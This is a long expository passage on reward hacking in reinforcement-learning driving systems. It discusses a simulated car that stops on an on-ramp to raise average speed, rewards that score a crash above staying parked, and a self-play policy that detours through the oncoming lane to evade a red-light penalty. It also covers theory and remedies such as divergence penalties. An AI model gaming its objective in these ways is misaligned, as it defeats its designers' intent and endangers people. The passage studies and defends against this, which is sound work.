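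Detectors are usually judged by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. For the car that stopped on the ramp, the two detectors that used averages reached 52.7% and 55.4%, and the one that used the range reached 71.4%. The detectors that used averages did much better at a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one (88.9%), and the range detector did best on the pandemic task (88.1%). Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

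These figures come from few policies. The task with the stopped car had 23, of which 7 were problematic. Pairing each problematic policy with each of the other 16 gives 112 pairs, and 71.4% means that 80 of them were ranked in the right order. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the team left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. Even so, the detectors often missed something that a person watching the simulation would notice within a minute.

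Engineers could also add a detector to the training objective to steer the policy away from suspicious behaviour. Pan and colleagues warn that training would then optimise the policy against the detector, so the policy could learn to exploit whatever the detector misses.

### When two rewards can conflict

The merging car raises a more general question, which is whether any proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite order:

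$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average returns under the two rewards. Merging and stopping are such a pair. Stopping gives the higher average speed and merging gives the better commute.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows that a reward can safely leave some things out, but that it is easy to leave out too much. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy reward counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, it never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the owner's reward, although the two rewards sometimes disagree about whether plans are tied. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

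Skalse and colleagues prove that, for most realistic learners, no useful proxy passes this test. Suppose the true reward gives 1 point for each unit of progress and subtracts 2 for each hard brake, while the proxy subtracts only 1. A change in driving that gains 1.5 units of progress through one extra hard brake raises the proxy reward by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. Better weights reduce the range of changes that cause this conflict but don't eliminate it. If the proxy subtracts 1.9, a change that gains 1.95 units through one extra hard brake still raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

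A policy that chooses its actions with adjustable probabilities can change its behaviour by arbitrarily small amounts in every direction, so some change will fall in the window. The theorem states that two rewards avoid conflict over all such policies only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The same is true when considering only nearly optimal policies, or only those that almost always choose the same action.

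The result is different when the machine picks from a finite list of policies, because the list may contain no policy that falls in the window. Skalse and colleagues prove that in this case there is always a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof used but left unstated. If we count how often each policy takes each action in each state, the policies' counts must not all lie on a single line.

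The theorem does not predict that hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. They also observed in 2022 that care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice. They advise limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before using it.

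### Staying close to ordinary driving

If nearly every proxy is hackable, the word "hackable" no longer separates sensible proxies from absurd ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that does. It starts from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

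Both parts are needed. Training a car on the true reward with its sign flipped will produce terrible driving, but this is not reward hacking, because the flipped reward was never a plausible stand-in for the true one. An imperfect policy that still improves on what people were doing before is not reward hacking either.

Average speed meets the definition, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that it correlated with short commutes under a base policy trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for the same proxy, the only one among the cases they tested. The results are compatible because Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on runs of networks that were being trained on the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured it on driving that resembles people's. People rarely stop on an on-ramp and stay there, so the two rewards rarely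 diverge in their driving.

This suggests a remedy, which is to optimise the proxy but penalise the policy for departing from the base policy:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\mu_\pi$ gives the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps weighted less. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over what the new policy does. It becomes very large when the new policy spends much of its time on something that the base policy almost never does. Suppose the base policy, which drives like a human, has the car stopped on the ramp 0.1% of the time, and the new policy has it stopped there half the time. Then $\chi^2$ is about 250. If the base policy's share is 0.01% instead, $\chi^2$ rises to about 2,500, while the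 more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which uses the logarithm of the ratio, rises only from 2.8 to 3.9.

In the theory, the strength of the penalty is $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation and $\sigma$ measures how much the proxy reward varies under the base policy. When $r$ is 0.9, the square root is 0.44, and when $r$ is 0.3, it is 0.95, so a less correlated proxy needs a stronger penalty.

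Comparing only the actions would be easier, and developers of language models usually do that. But small differences in action can add up. Suppose a base policy has a 0.1% chance of stopping for good at each step, and a new policy has a 1% chance. Their choices differ by less than one percentage point per step, but over 300 steps the chance of getting stuck rises from 26% to 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of penalties based only on actions, none can guarantee that a higher score means an improvement over the base policy. Their own penalty gives a lower bound on the change in true reward, as long as the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. If the bound is above zero, the true reward has improved, but training isn't guaranteed to raise the bound that far.

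To estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$, they train a second network to predict which of the two policies produced a given situation and action. The table lists their traffic results. The true reward is negative because it counts commute time as a loss, so values closer to zero are better.

| How the policy was trained | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Imitating human-like driving (base policy) | −2.28 |
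| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Proxy reward, $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy reward, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Training without a penalty produced a result 25 times worse than the base policy. With the recommended penalty, training achieved about 84% of the improvement possible with the true reward. Penalties on actions did nearly as well here, so the stronger evidence for the recommended penalty comes from the insulin and pandemic tasks, where penalising actions helped little or not at all.

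The strength of the penalty mattered more than its type, and setting it too low did far more damage than setting it too high. With the recommended penalty, the true reward was −54.35 at a quarter of the best strength and −1.85 at five times the best strength. Laidlaw and colleagues reported the strength that gave the best true reward, but Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can select it this way when the true reward is unknown.

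Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with this method did things that the base policy never did. They traced this to the second network, which had too little training to estimate the ratio well. More training reduced the problem. Their own method considers every reward with a given correlation to the proxy and trains the policy for the worst of them. It did better in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. The designer still has to choose the correlation.

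Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct the proxy instead. Their system runs both the policy trained on the proxy and a reference policy, collects judgements about which run is better, and learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour people dislike. In most of their tasks, this needed fewer judgements than the alternatives. The exception was traffic, where its advantage was not statistically significant. The judgements were also simulated from the true reward with some random errors, whereas real people can make systematic errors, as did the people who thought the robot hand was holding the object.

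### From a simulated ramp to a real motorway

In a simulation the researchers write both rewards, so they can measure exactly how far the two diverge and what happens when they change one setting. The basic finding doesn't depend much on the details of Flow, because any fleet rewarded for average speed can earn more by holding a few cars still if this lets many others go faster.

These experiments don't show how often this would happen in a real project. Pan and colleagues chose proxies that they expected might fail. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings to make sure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, which is a sensible way to test a remedy but doesn't give an estimate of the risk. Audits of driving rewards that researchers intended to work give better evidence about ordinary practice. The network size at which the car stopped merging is also specific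 to this task, so it can't serve as a safety limit for a real car.

The simulated drivers are simple too, and wait forever behind the stopped car, while real ones would sound their horns, try to get round it or call the police. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies Skalse and colleagues' approach to rewards to such differences between a simulator and reality. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in the real world. Over large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator's ranking of every policy matches the real one, and even for a short list of policies there is no general guarantee against it. A policy that merges well in Flow could therefore do worse on a road than one that scored lower in Flow.

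Real fleets have so far been used under close supervision and for a different purpose, smoothing traffic. In November 2022, researchers tested 100 cars on Interstate 24 in Nashville, using some controllers trained with RL and others based on mathematical models. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes this as the largest test of automated vehicles for that purpose. The cars drove in the morning rush hour on five days, after researchers had spent months planning the test and trained more than 150 drivers, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

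*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Trajectory Data* (2024) describes how one such controller learned. The simulator replayed recorded trips from the same motorway, with one learning car behind the recorded one and usually 24 simulated human drivers behind that. The learning car was meant to absorb waves of braking so that the drivers behind it used less energy. Recorded trips make the traffic ahead more realistic, but this simulator had a single lane, so it could not reveal a policy that blocks a ramp. An energy reward can have a similar loophole if it counts energy per minute rather than per kilometre, because a parked car uses very little. The cars in Nashville had only partial automation, which requires a driver to supervise at all times. If a controller had stopped on a ramp, that driver could have driven on.

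## Driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited driving rewards that, unlike those of Pan and colleagues, were meant to work. They collected every paper on RL for autonomous driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus several from respected driving venues, for a total of 19.

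They studied ten of these closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details. They then looked for eight faults:

1. The reward includes shaping without a method that keeps the best policy the same.
2. One drive earns a higher return than another that almost everyone would consider better.
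3. The reward accepts more risk than people would.
4. Trained cars show a bad habit that the reward encourages.
5. The reward leaves out a result that matters, such as passengers' comfort.
6. It counts the same result twice, for example by penalising both collisions and repair bills.
7. The designers adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved well.
8. The publication does not fully describe the task.

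Any of the first four means that something is wrong with the reward. Knox and colleagues treat the other four as warnings.

### A crash compared with a parked car

The test for the second fault compares two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car stays parked, and in the other it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Both returns can be estimated for nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth task a collision appears to be impossible). Seven of those nine give the crash a higher return than staying parked.

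One of the seven reward functions came with the widely used driving simulator CARLA in 2017. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and it subtracts up to 2 points for straying into the other lane. Knox and colleagues report that it also subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which cancels out 0.02 mm of progress. On a 1 km trip, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway in the wrong lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while a parked car scores 0.

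Other rewards had larger collision penalties, but the car could quickly regain the lost points. A 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout gives about 5 points every tenth of a second at the highest-scoring speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so 0.2 seconds of driving offsets the penalty. Another of the seven has no collision penalty, but it comes from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by real-world standards.

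The roundabout reward also subtracts 1 point per second to encourage the car to hurry. A car stuck behind a broken-down lorry therefore loses more points by waiting eleven seconds than by hitting it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes this as a general problem with rewards that keep subtracting points for lost time while an obstacle blocks the road.

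Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted during training. With discounting, a drive that ends in a crash would still score higher than staying parked under the seven rewards, because discounting shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the points the car collected on the way there.

### The break-even crash rate

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but this says little about how much risk they accept. To measure that, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. Suppose a fraction $p$ of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway. The two options are equal when

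$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the return. This value of $p$ is the indifference point. Rearranging gives the number of successful trips for each crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G(\text{idle})-G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success})-G(\text{idle})}$$

The numerator is how much less reward a crash earns than parking, and the denominator is how much more a successful trip earns than parking. The crashing car also covers half a trip, so the distance per collision is $(p/(1-p)+0.5)$ times the trip length.

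In their made-up example, a crash returns −10, parking −5 and success 10. Compared with parking, a crash loses 5 points and a success gains 15, so one success for every three crashes is enough to break even. If each full trip is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway through on average, the break-even point is (0.33 + 0.5) × 1 = 0.83 km per collision.

One of the two real rewards, published by Isele and colleagues in 2018, trains a car to cross an intersection. It gives 1 point for getting across, and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A four-second crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and staying put until the 20-second limit returns −1. Compared with staying put, a crossing gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1, so the car breaks even at about 5 successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is roughly 20 m long, which puts the break-even point at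 one collision every 0.11 km.

The time limit has a large effect on the break-even point. The same paper allows 60 seconds when something blocks the car's view, which lowers the parked car's return to −3. With otherwise identical assumptions, that lower return reduces the break-even point to fewer than 2 successful crossings per crash. A reader who knows only the collision penalty cannot calculate this, which is one reason an incomplete description is a warning sign.

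The strictest of the nine rewards belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving slowly through crowds. Its collision penalty increases with the square of the speed, and its break-even point is about 25 successful trips per crash. The trips are only 40 m long, though, so this is still one collision per kilometre. (The audit's appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash. The reward formula actually gives about −2,342, which agrees with the published break-even point.)

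For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-recorded crashes. They estimated a drunk teenager's crash rate by taking the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds, who crash most often per mile, and multiplying it by 37. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed this often would score at least as well by driving as by staying parked. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed up to 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

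The comparison is rough, because police records omit many minor bumps, and a collision at walking pace in a crowd differs from one on a motorway. These problems could plausibly change the result by a factor of ten or more, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

### Hints about how to drive

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, and thought that 2 more arguably did. Some gave points for staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles. Others penalised changing lanes or turning the wheel. They encourage habits that are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

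They studied eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. Potential-based shaping would have guaranteed that the best policy stayed the same. Only one paper discussed undesirable effects of the shaping. Its racing cars took slower lines through bends because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre of the track.

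In eight papers, researchers explained how they had designed their rewards, and in all eight they had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of terms, trained a car, looked at how it drove and changed the terms or weights until they were satisfied. This probably explains why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the published work, since anyone who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward.

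A tuned reward may work only with the algorithm and settings that its designers used while tuning it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train for longer once they have chosen the final reward. This can be harmful, because in Pan and colleagues' experiments with a flawed reward, extra training eventually made performance on the true objective worse.

Complicated rewards can be fragile, as a later experiment showed. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars with a reward that combines points for speed, position and heading, taken from Roach, a popular RL system for CARLA. They then quadrupled the number of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over in each update, normally a harmless way to speed up training. The driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the cars had spent most of their training standing still, which scored well for position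 and heading.

Knox and colleagues consider trial and error in reward design reasonable in two cases. Designers may be tuning a shaping bonus that they keep separate from the true reward, or they may learn from watching the car that they had misunderstood what they wanted. Some self-play systems don't commit to one set of reward weights. In Sisask (2026), *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, training draws most of the weights at random and gives them to the policy as inputs.

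### The car that never moves

The obvious repair is a much larger collision penalty, but this can stop a car from learning to drive at all. Suppose that finishing a trip earns 1 point, parking earns 0 and a crash loses $C$. A car that crashes on a fraction $c$ of its trips does better by driving than by parking only if

$$(1-c) - cC > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad C < \frac{1-c}{c}$$

A beginner that crashes on half its trips will drive only if $C$ is below 1. At a crash rate of 10% the limit is 9, and at 1% it is 99. Matching even the drunk teenager's rate of roughly one crash per 2,000 km would take a penalty of about 2,000 on 1 km trips. With that penalty, the beginner loses about 1,000 points per trip on average, so it correctly learns to stay parked and never improves.

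Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a lenient reward. The penalty a learner can tolerate depends on how well it already drives, so any value low enough for a beginner will be far too low for a competent driver. They suggest fixing the true penalty in advance, starting training with a much smaller one and raising it gradually as the car improves. The leniency is then a temporary form of shaping, and the final stage of training uses the true reward. They also suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well, but they tested neither remedy.

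To decide what the true penalty should be, Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, because governments already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to a passenger and deaths are the only harm counted, the benefit equals the harm at one death per 580,000 trips.

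*DriveMind* (2025) describes earlier systems whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and their cars ended up barely moving. Under that reward, a parked car already has the best possible score. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another reward term, a small bonus for every moment without a collision. It has a similar weakness because a parked car receives it too.

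Roach's reward gave the car points for standing still at red lights, and CARLA's lights stay red much longer than they stay green. Jaeger and colleagues found that some cars learned to wait through the green light to collect points during the next red one. Many of the cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

Designers now often add a safeguard to keep the car from learning to stay still. The reward in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a large collision penalty with a penalty for unnecessary stops. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) ends an attempt when the car has stayed below a minimum speed for ten seconds.

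Abouelazm and colleagues propose replacing the weights with a rulebook, in which designers rank the rules by importance. This makes priorities clear, but if avoiding collisions comes strictly first and every drive carries some risk, staying parked always ranks highest, as it would with an infinite penalty. One earlier system with strictly ranked goals also gave each goal a threshold. Choosing the threshold for collisions means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is the same decision that setting a weight requires.

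### Driving rewards since the audit

In 2024 Abouelazm and colleagues still found many of the same faults. Most rewards simply added their terms together, and many gave the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They recommend a collision penalty that depends on severity, plus a continuous penalty for near misses. The near-miss penalty could use time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would touch if neither changed course or speed. By Knox and colleagues' standard this penalty is shaping, because a near miss is a way of driving rather than a harmful result. Designers would therefore need to check that it doesn't make a worse policy optimal.

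More recent rewards distinguish between victims, though not always sensibly. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for finishing, and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. On these terms alone, a car gains nothing by swerving off the road to avoid a pedestrian, even when the roadside is empty.

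A good example for the break-even test is the reward that Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, used to train a driving system developed with the Chinese carmaker XPENG. It has only two parts:

$$r = \text{progress}\times I(\text{no collision}) - I(\text{collision})$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Progress is measured against a recorded human drive and capped at 1. A parked car scores 0, a successful drive scores 1, and a crash scores −1 however far the car got first. The reward therefore passes the first test. For the second test, $0 = p - (1-p)$ gives $p = 1/2$, or one success per crash. The break-even distance is therefore 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 trip lengths.

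The "trips" in its main experiments are simulated scenes that last eight seconds. At 45 km/h a car covers 100 m in that time, so the reward alone would favour driving over parking even with a crash every 150 m. But Guo and colleagues first train the car to imitate human drivers, then add a penalty during RL for departing from the imitation policy. A policy with a 50% chance of crashing on each trip would be very different from human driving.

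The table applies the same test to three other recent rewards, counting only their points for progress or finishing and their collision penalties.

| Reward | Parked | Finished | Crash halfway | Break-even distance per crash, in trip lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 0 | 100 | 49 | None: the crash scores more than parking |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) | 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
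| Guo and colleagues | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *PerlAD*, hitting a vehicle | 0 | 1 | about −30 | about 30 |
| Gao and colleagues, hitting a pedestrian | 0 | 1 | about −50 | about 50 |

Gao and colleagues' penalties look much stricter, but their simulations last two seconds, in which a car can travel at most 24 m at the system's top speed of 12 m/s. The break-even distances are therefore roughly 0.7 km for vehicles and 1.2 km for pedestrians. Their full reward also subtracts points for departing from a recorded human drive, so a parked car loses points whenever the human drove away.

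Penalties of this size are still far below what a human crash rate would require. The clearer change is that more of the caution now comes from sources other than the penalty, especially from imitating people. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* still lists misaligned rewards among the main obstacles to using RL for driving, because designers have to reduce safety, comfort, efficiency and traffic law to one number.

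Some of the work of checking a reward can now be automated. Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no systematic method other than Knox and colleagues' manual checks. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software to search a simplified model of the car and its reward for violations of a stated rule, such as that gains elsewhere must not make up for a loss of safety reward. If the software finds a violation, the designers can correct the reward before training begins.

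### A faulty reward and a competent driver

Knox and colleagues tested only the reward formulas, so their findings don't show that the trained cars drive badly. Under all nine formulas, a successful trip earns more reward than a crash, so the formulas favour arriving safely if a car can always do so. The faults matter when a safe arrival isn't certain and the car has to either take a risk or wait.

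Jaeger and colleagues' reward is a useful test of this distinction because it clearly can give a car that crashes a higher score than one that stays parked. It gives 1 point for each percent of the route completed, reduces those points during minor offences such as speeding, and ends the attempt with a 1-point penalty after a collision. They deliberately kept the penalty small so that a car in early training would not lose points by starting to drive.

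The resulting system scored 64 out of 100 on difficult CARLA routes, 42 points more than Roach and 57 more than another RL system. The score measures route completion, with deductions for collisions and other offences. Much of the advantage came from training on 30 times as much data. With the original amount of data and each reward at its better setting, the new reward scored 38 and Roach's scored 34, so the new reward was clearly no worse.

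It works because a crash also ends the car's chance to earn more. A car that can finish the route loses 51 points by crashing halfway, made up of the 1-point penalty and the 50 points it could still have earned. This deterrent shrinks as the car approaches its destination, and with 5% of the route left a crash loses only 6 points. The deterrent is also weak if the car is stuck. If the road is blocked halfway and the car can only wait forever or try to squeeze through a gap, trying earns as much on average as waiting when the chance of success is about 2%, even if every failure is a crash.

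Guo and colleagues' car also drove much more safely than its reward required. It crashed in about one in 60 test scenes with reacting traffic (1.68%), while the break-even rate was one in two. Only part of this safety came from the reward. Imitation alone had already reduced crashes to 2.34%, and ordinary RL reduced them to 2.21%. The rest of the improvement came from adding a second network that predicts collisions and makes the policy propose another movement when it predicts one.

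Making that network more sensitive reduced crashes further, to 1.47%, but progress fell from 94% to 77.5% of the recorded human drives. Guo and colleagues prefer the faster setting, which also scores higher under their reward. For the slower setting to score higher, the penalty for a crash would have to be roughly 80 times the reward for a complete drive. The drunk teenager's crash rate would imply a penalty of about 20,000 times that reward for scenes 100 m long. By that standard the slower setting is better, unless its hesitation causes crashes that the eight-second scenes are too short to include.

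Even the effect of a single term can be hard to predict from the formula. Gao and colleagues trained versions of their car with different parts of the reward and tested them on ten difficult simulated routes. With only the points for staying close to a recorded drive, the car had 0.83 collisions per 100 m. Adding the collision penalty halved this to 0.41, and adding penalties for crossing lane markings halved it again to 0.21. Collisions fell further, to 0.09, when they added a reward for progress, although one might expect that to make the car more reckless.

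## Cars trained against copies of themselves

Much of the caution in recent driving systems comes from imitating people, but self-play uses no human examples. The learning car shares the road with copies of itself, so the traffic improves as the car does, and nobody has to record or program the other drivers. Self-play had already produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple applied it to driving on a huge scale, using their simulator, Gigaflow.

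### One network behind every car

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The worlds use eight artificial town maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors to make 128 versions. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination. A single neural network controls all the road users, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. It takes in the nearby road layout, the traffic lights and the positions and speeds of the 20 nearest road users, but no camera images.

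If every copy drove in the same way, the network would learn to deal with only one kind of driver. Gigaflow therefore draws new reward weights for each road user at the start of every attempt. The collision penalty, for example, is

$$-(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. A collision at 10 m/s loses one driver 1 point and another 4, while reaching a destination earns 1. The network receives a driver's own weights as inputs, so it can learn suitable behaviour for each setting. It never receives the weights of the other drivers. Some of them are careful, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic, and the network has to cope without knowing which is which. After training, engineers can set the weights to get a cautious or an aggressive driver from the same network.

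The team also deliberately made some cars drive badly. Up to 5% of cars occasionally stop detecting other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Training leaves out these cars' own experience, so the network learns to avoid bad drivers without learning to drive like them.

Discounting caused a problem at traffic lights. In Gigaflow, a reward loses 0.1% of its value for every 0.3 seconds of delay, so a 60-second wait reduces a 1-point reward for reaching a destination just beyond the light to 0.82 points. A driver whose red-light penalty is below 0.18 would score higher by running the light. The team kept red lights to 10 seconds or less, which cuts the loss to about 0.03. In later tests, the trained cars still waited at longer lights.

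One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and costs under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total.

The cars learned several manoeuvres that no reward term describes. They take turns when two lanes merge, sort out gridlock and make three-point turns to get around an accident. If traffic makes a three-point turn difficult, they may drive around the block instead. In a test where several motorway lanes narrowed to one, the cars merged reliably only after about 90 million km of training.

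Other good habits came directly from the reward, which penalises running red lights, reversing, leaving the road and harsh acceleration, and favours staying in the middle of the lane. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, but *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) counts nine individually tuned terms in it.

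### Three million kilometres among careful copies

The same policy beat the best earlier systems on three standard benchmarks without training on any of them. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, took their roads and starting positions from recordings of human drivers. Once a scene began, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, the standard formula from the merging experiments, controlled the other cars' speed. The paper's description of some of these tests as driving "amidst human drivers" is therefore only partly true. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the team judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

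In the best-known result, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, meaning a collision or leaving the road. For this test, the team put 50 copies in each world and set all their weights for safe driving. They also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, let the network act 15 times a second instead of about three, and made each car perceive itself as slightly larger than it was.

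For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. But human drivers meet people who are drunk, distracted or in a hurry, while each simulated car met only careful copies of itself. The simulation result shows that the copies coordinate extremely well with each other, but not how they would drive among people.

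### The attempt in Tartu

Sisask and two colleagues at the University of Tartu want to use a self-play policy in a real car in their city. In August 2026 they reported a first attempt, which kept Gigaflow's random reward weights but changed much else. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, using the open-source simulator PufferDrive. Their early simulated cars took bends at impossible speeds, so they added a limit on tyre grip. They also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the network this information. Without that variation, the policies made almost no progress in the CARLA simulator, where cars handle differently.

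Their networks had about 600,000 weights, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The one they studied most closely was a Transformer trained on 57 years of driving. The table compares its scores out of 100 with Gigaflow's.

| Benchmark | Best earlier system | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 90 | 93 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 | 23 |
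| Waymax | at most 94.3 | 99.2 | 96.4 |

The low CARLA scores make the policy look more dangerous than it was. It collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did, but it often took wrong turns and broke traffic rules. The team watched 110 of its red-light violations and estimated that 84% happened because the light changed after the car crossed the stop line. CARLA penalises this, but the team's own simulator did not.

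The other 16% were reward hacking. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive around the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalising cars for driving through the junction while the light is red. They are puzzled that Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, since its reward seems to have been very similar.

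They then built scenes on the Tartu map to find out which traffic rules the policy had learned:

- **Turning lanes.** A car that started in the wrong lane moved to the correct one before turning in 127 of 128 scenes. For left turns it did so only one to three seconds beforehand.
- **Priority at junctions.** In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road would have collided if neither slowed down. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes. Hiding the side road's stop line from the network changed what happened in only one scene.
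- **Crosswalks.** The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting to cross. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of scenes, drove behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%.

The reward had no term for giving way at junctions or crosswalks. Adding one would be difficult because the team has not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded. The junction result is the most worrying, because the cars had found a reliable way to avoid each other that did not follow the priority rules. A person driving on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not brake in time.

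The policy also relied on other drivers' help. In CARLA it sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked, and then neither moved to clear the road. Data from the training runs also suggest this reliance. About half of all collisions (49%) involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a car. The other driver's weight made little difference. If one careless driver is enough to cause a crash, testing a policy among careful copies will underestimate how often it crashes in mixed traffic.

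### Why copies can agree on the wrong rule

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. If both keep to their right, or both to their left, they pass safely and earn 1 point each. If they choose differently, they collide and lose 1 point each. When a fraction $q$ of drivers keep right, the average rewards are

$$\text{keep right: } 2q-1 \qquad\qquad \text{keep left: } 1-2q$$

Keeping right earns more when $q$ is above one half, and keeping left earns more when it is below. Untrained copies choose at random, so $q$ starts near one half. A small chance majority on one side makes that side slightly more rewarding, so training makes it more common until every car uses it. Both outcomes earn a full point per meeting, so nothing in the reward favours the side that people use. A policy that settles on the left scores 1 among its copies, the same as one that settles on the right, but it scores −1 among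 people who keep right.

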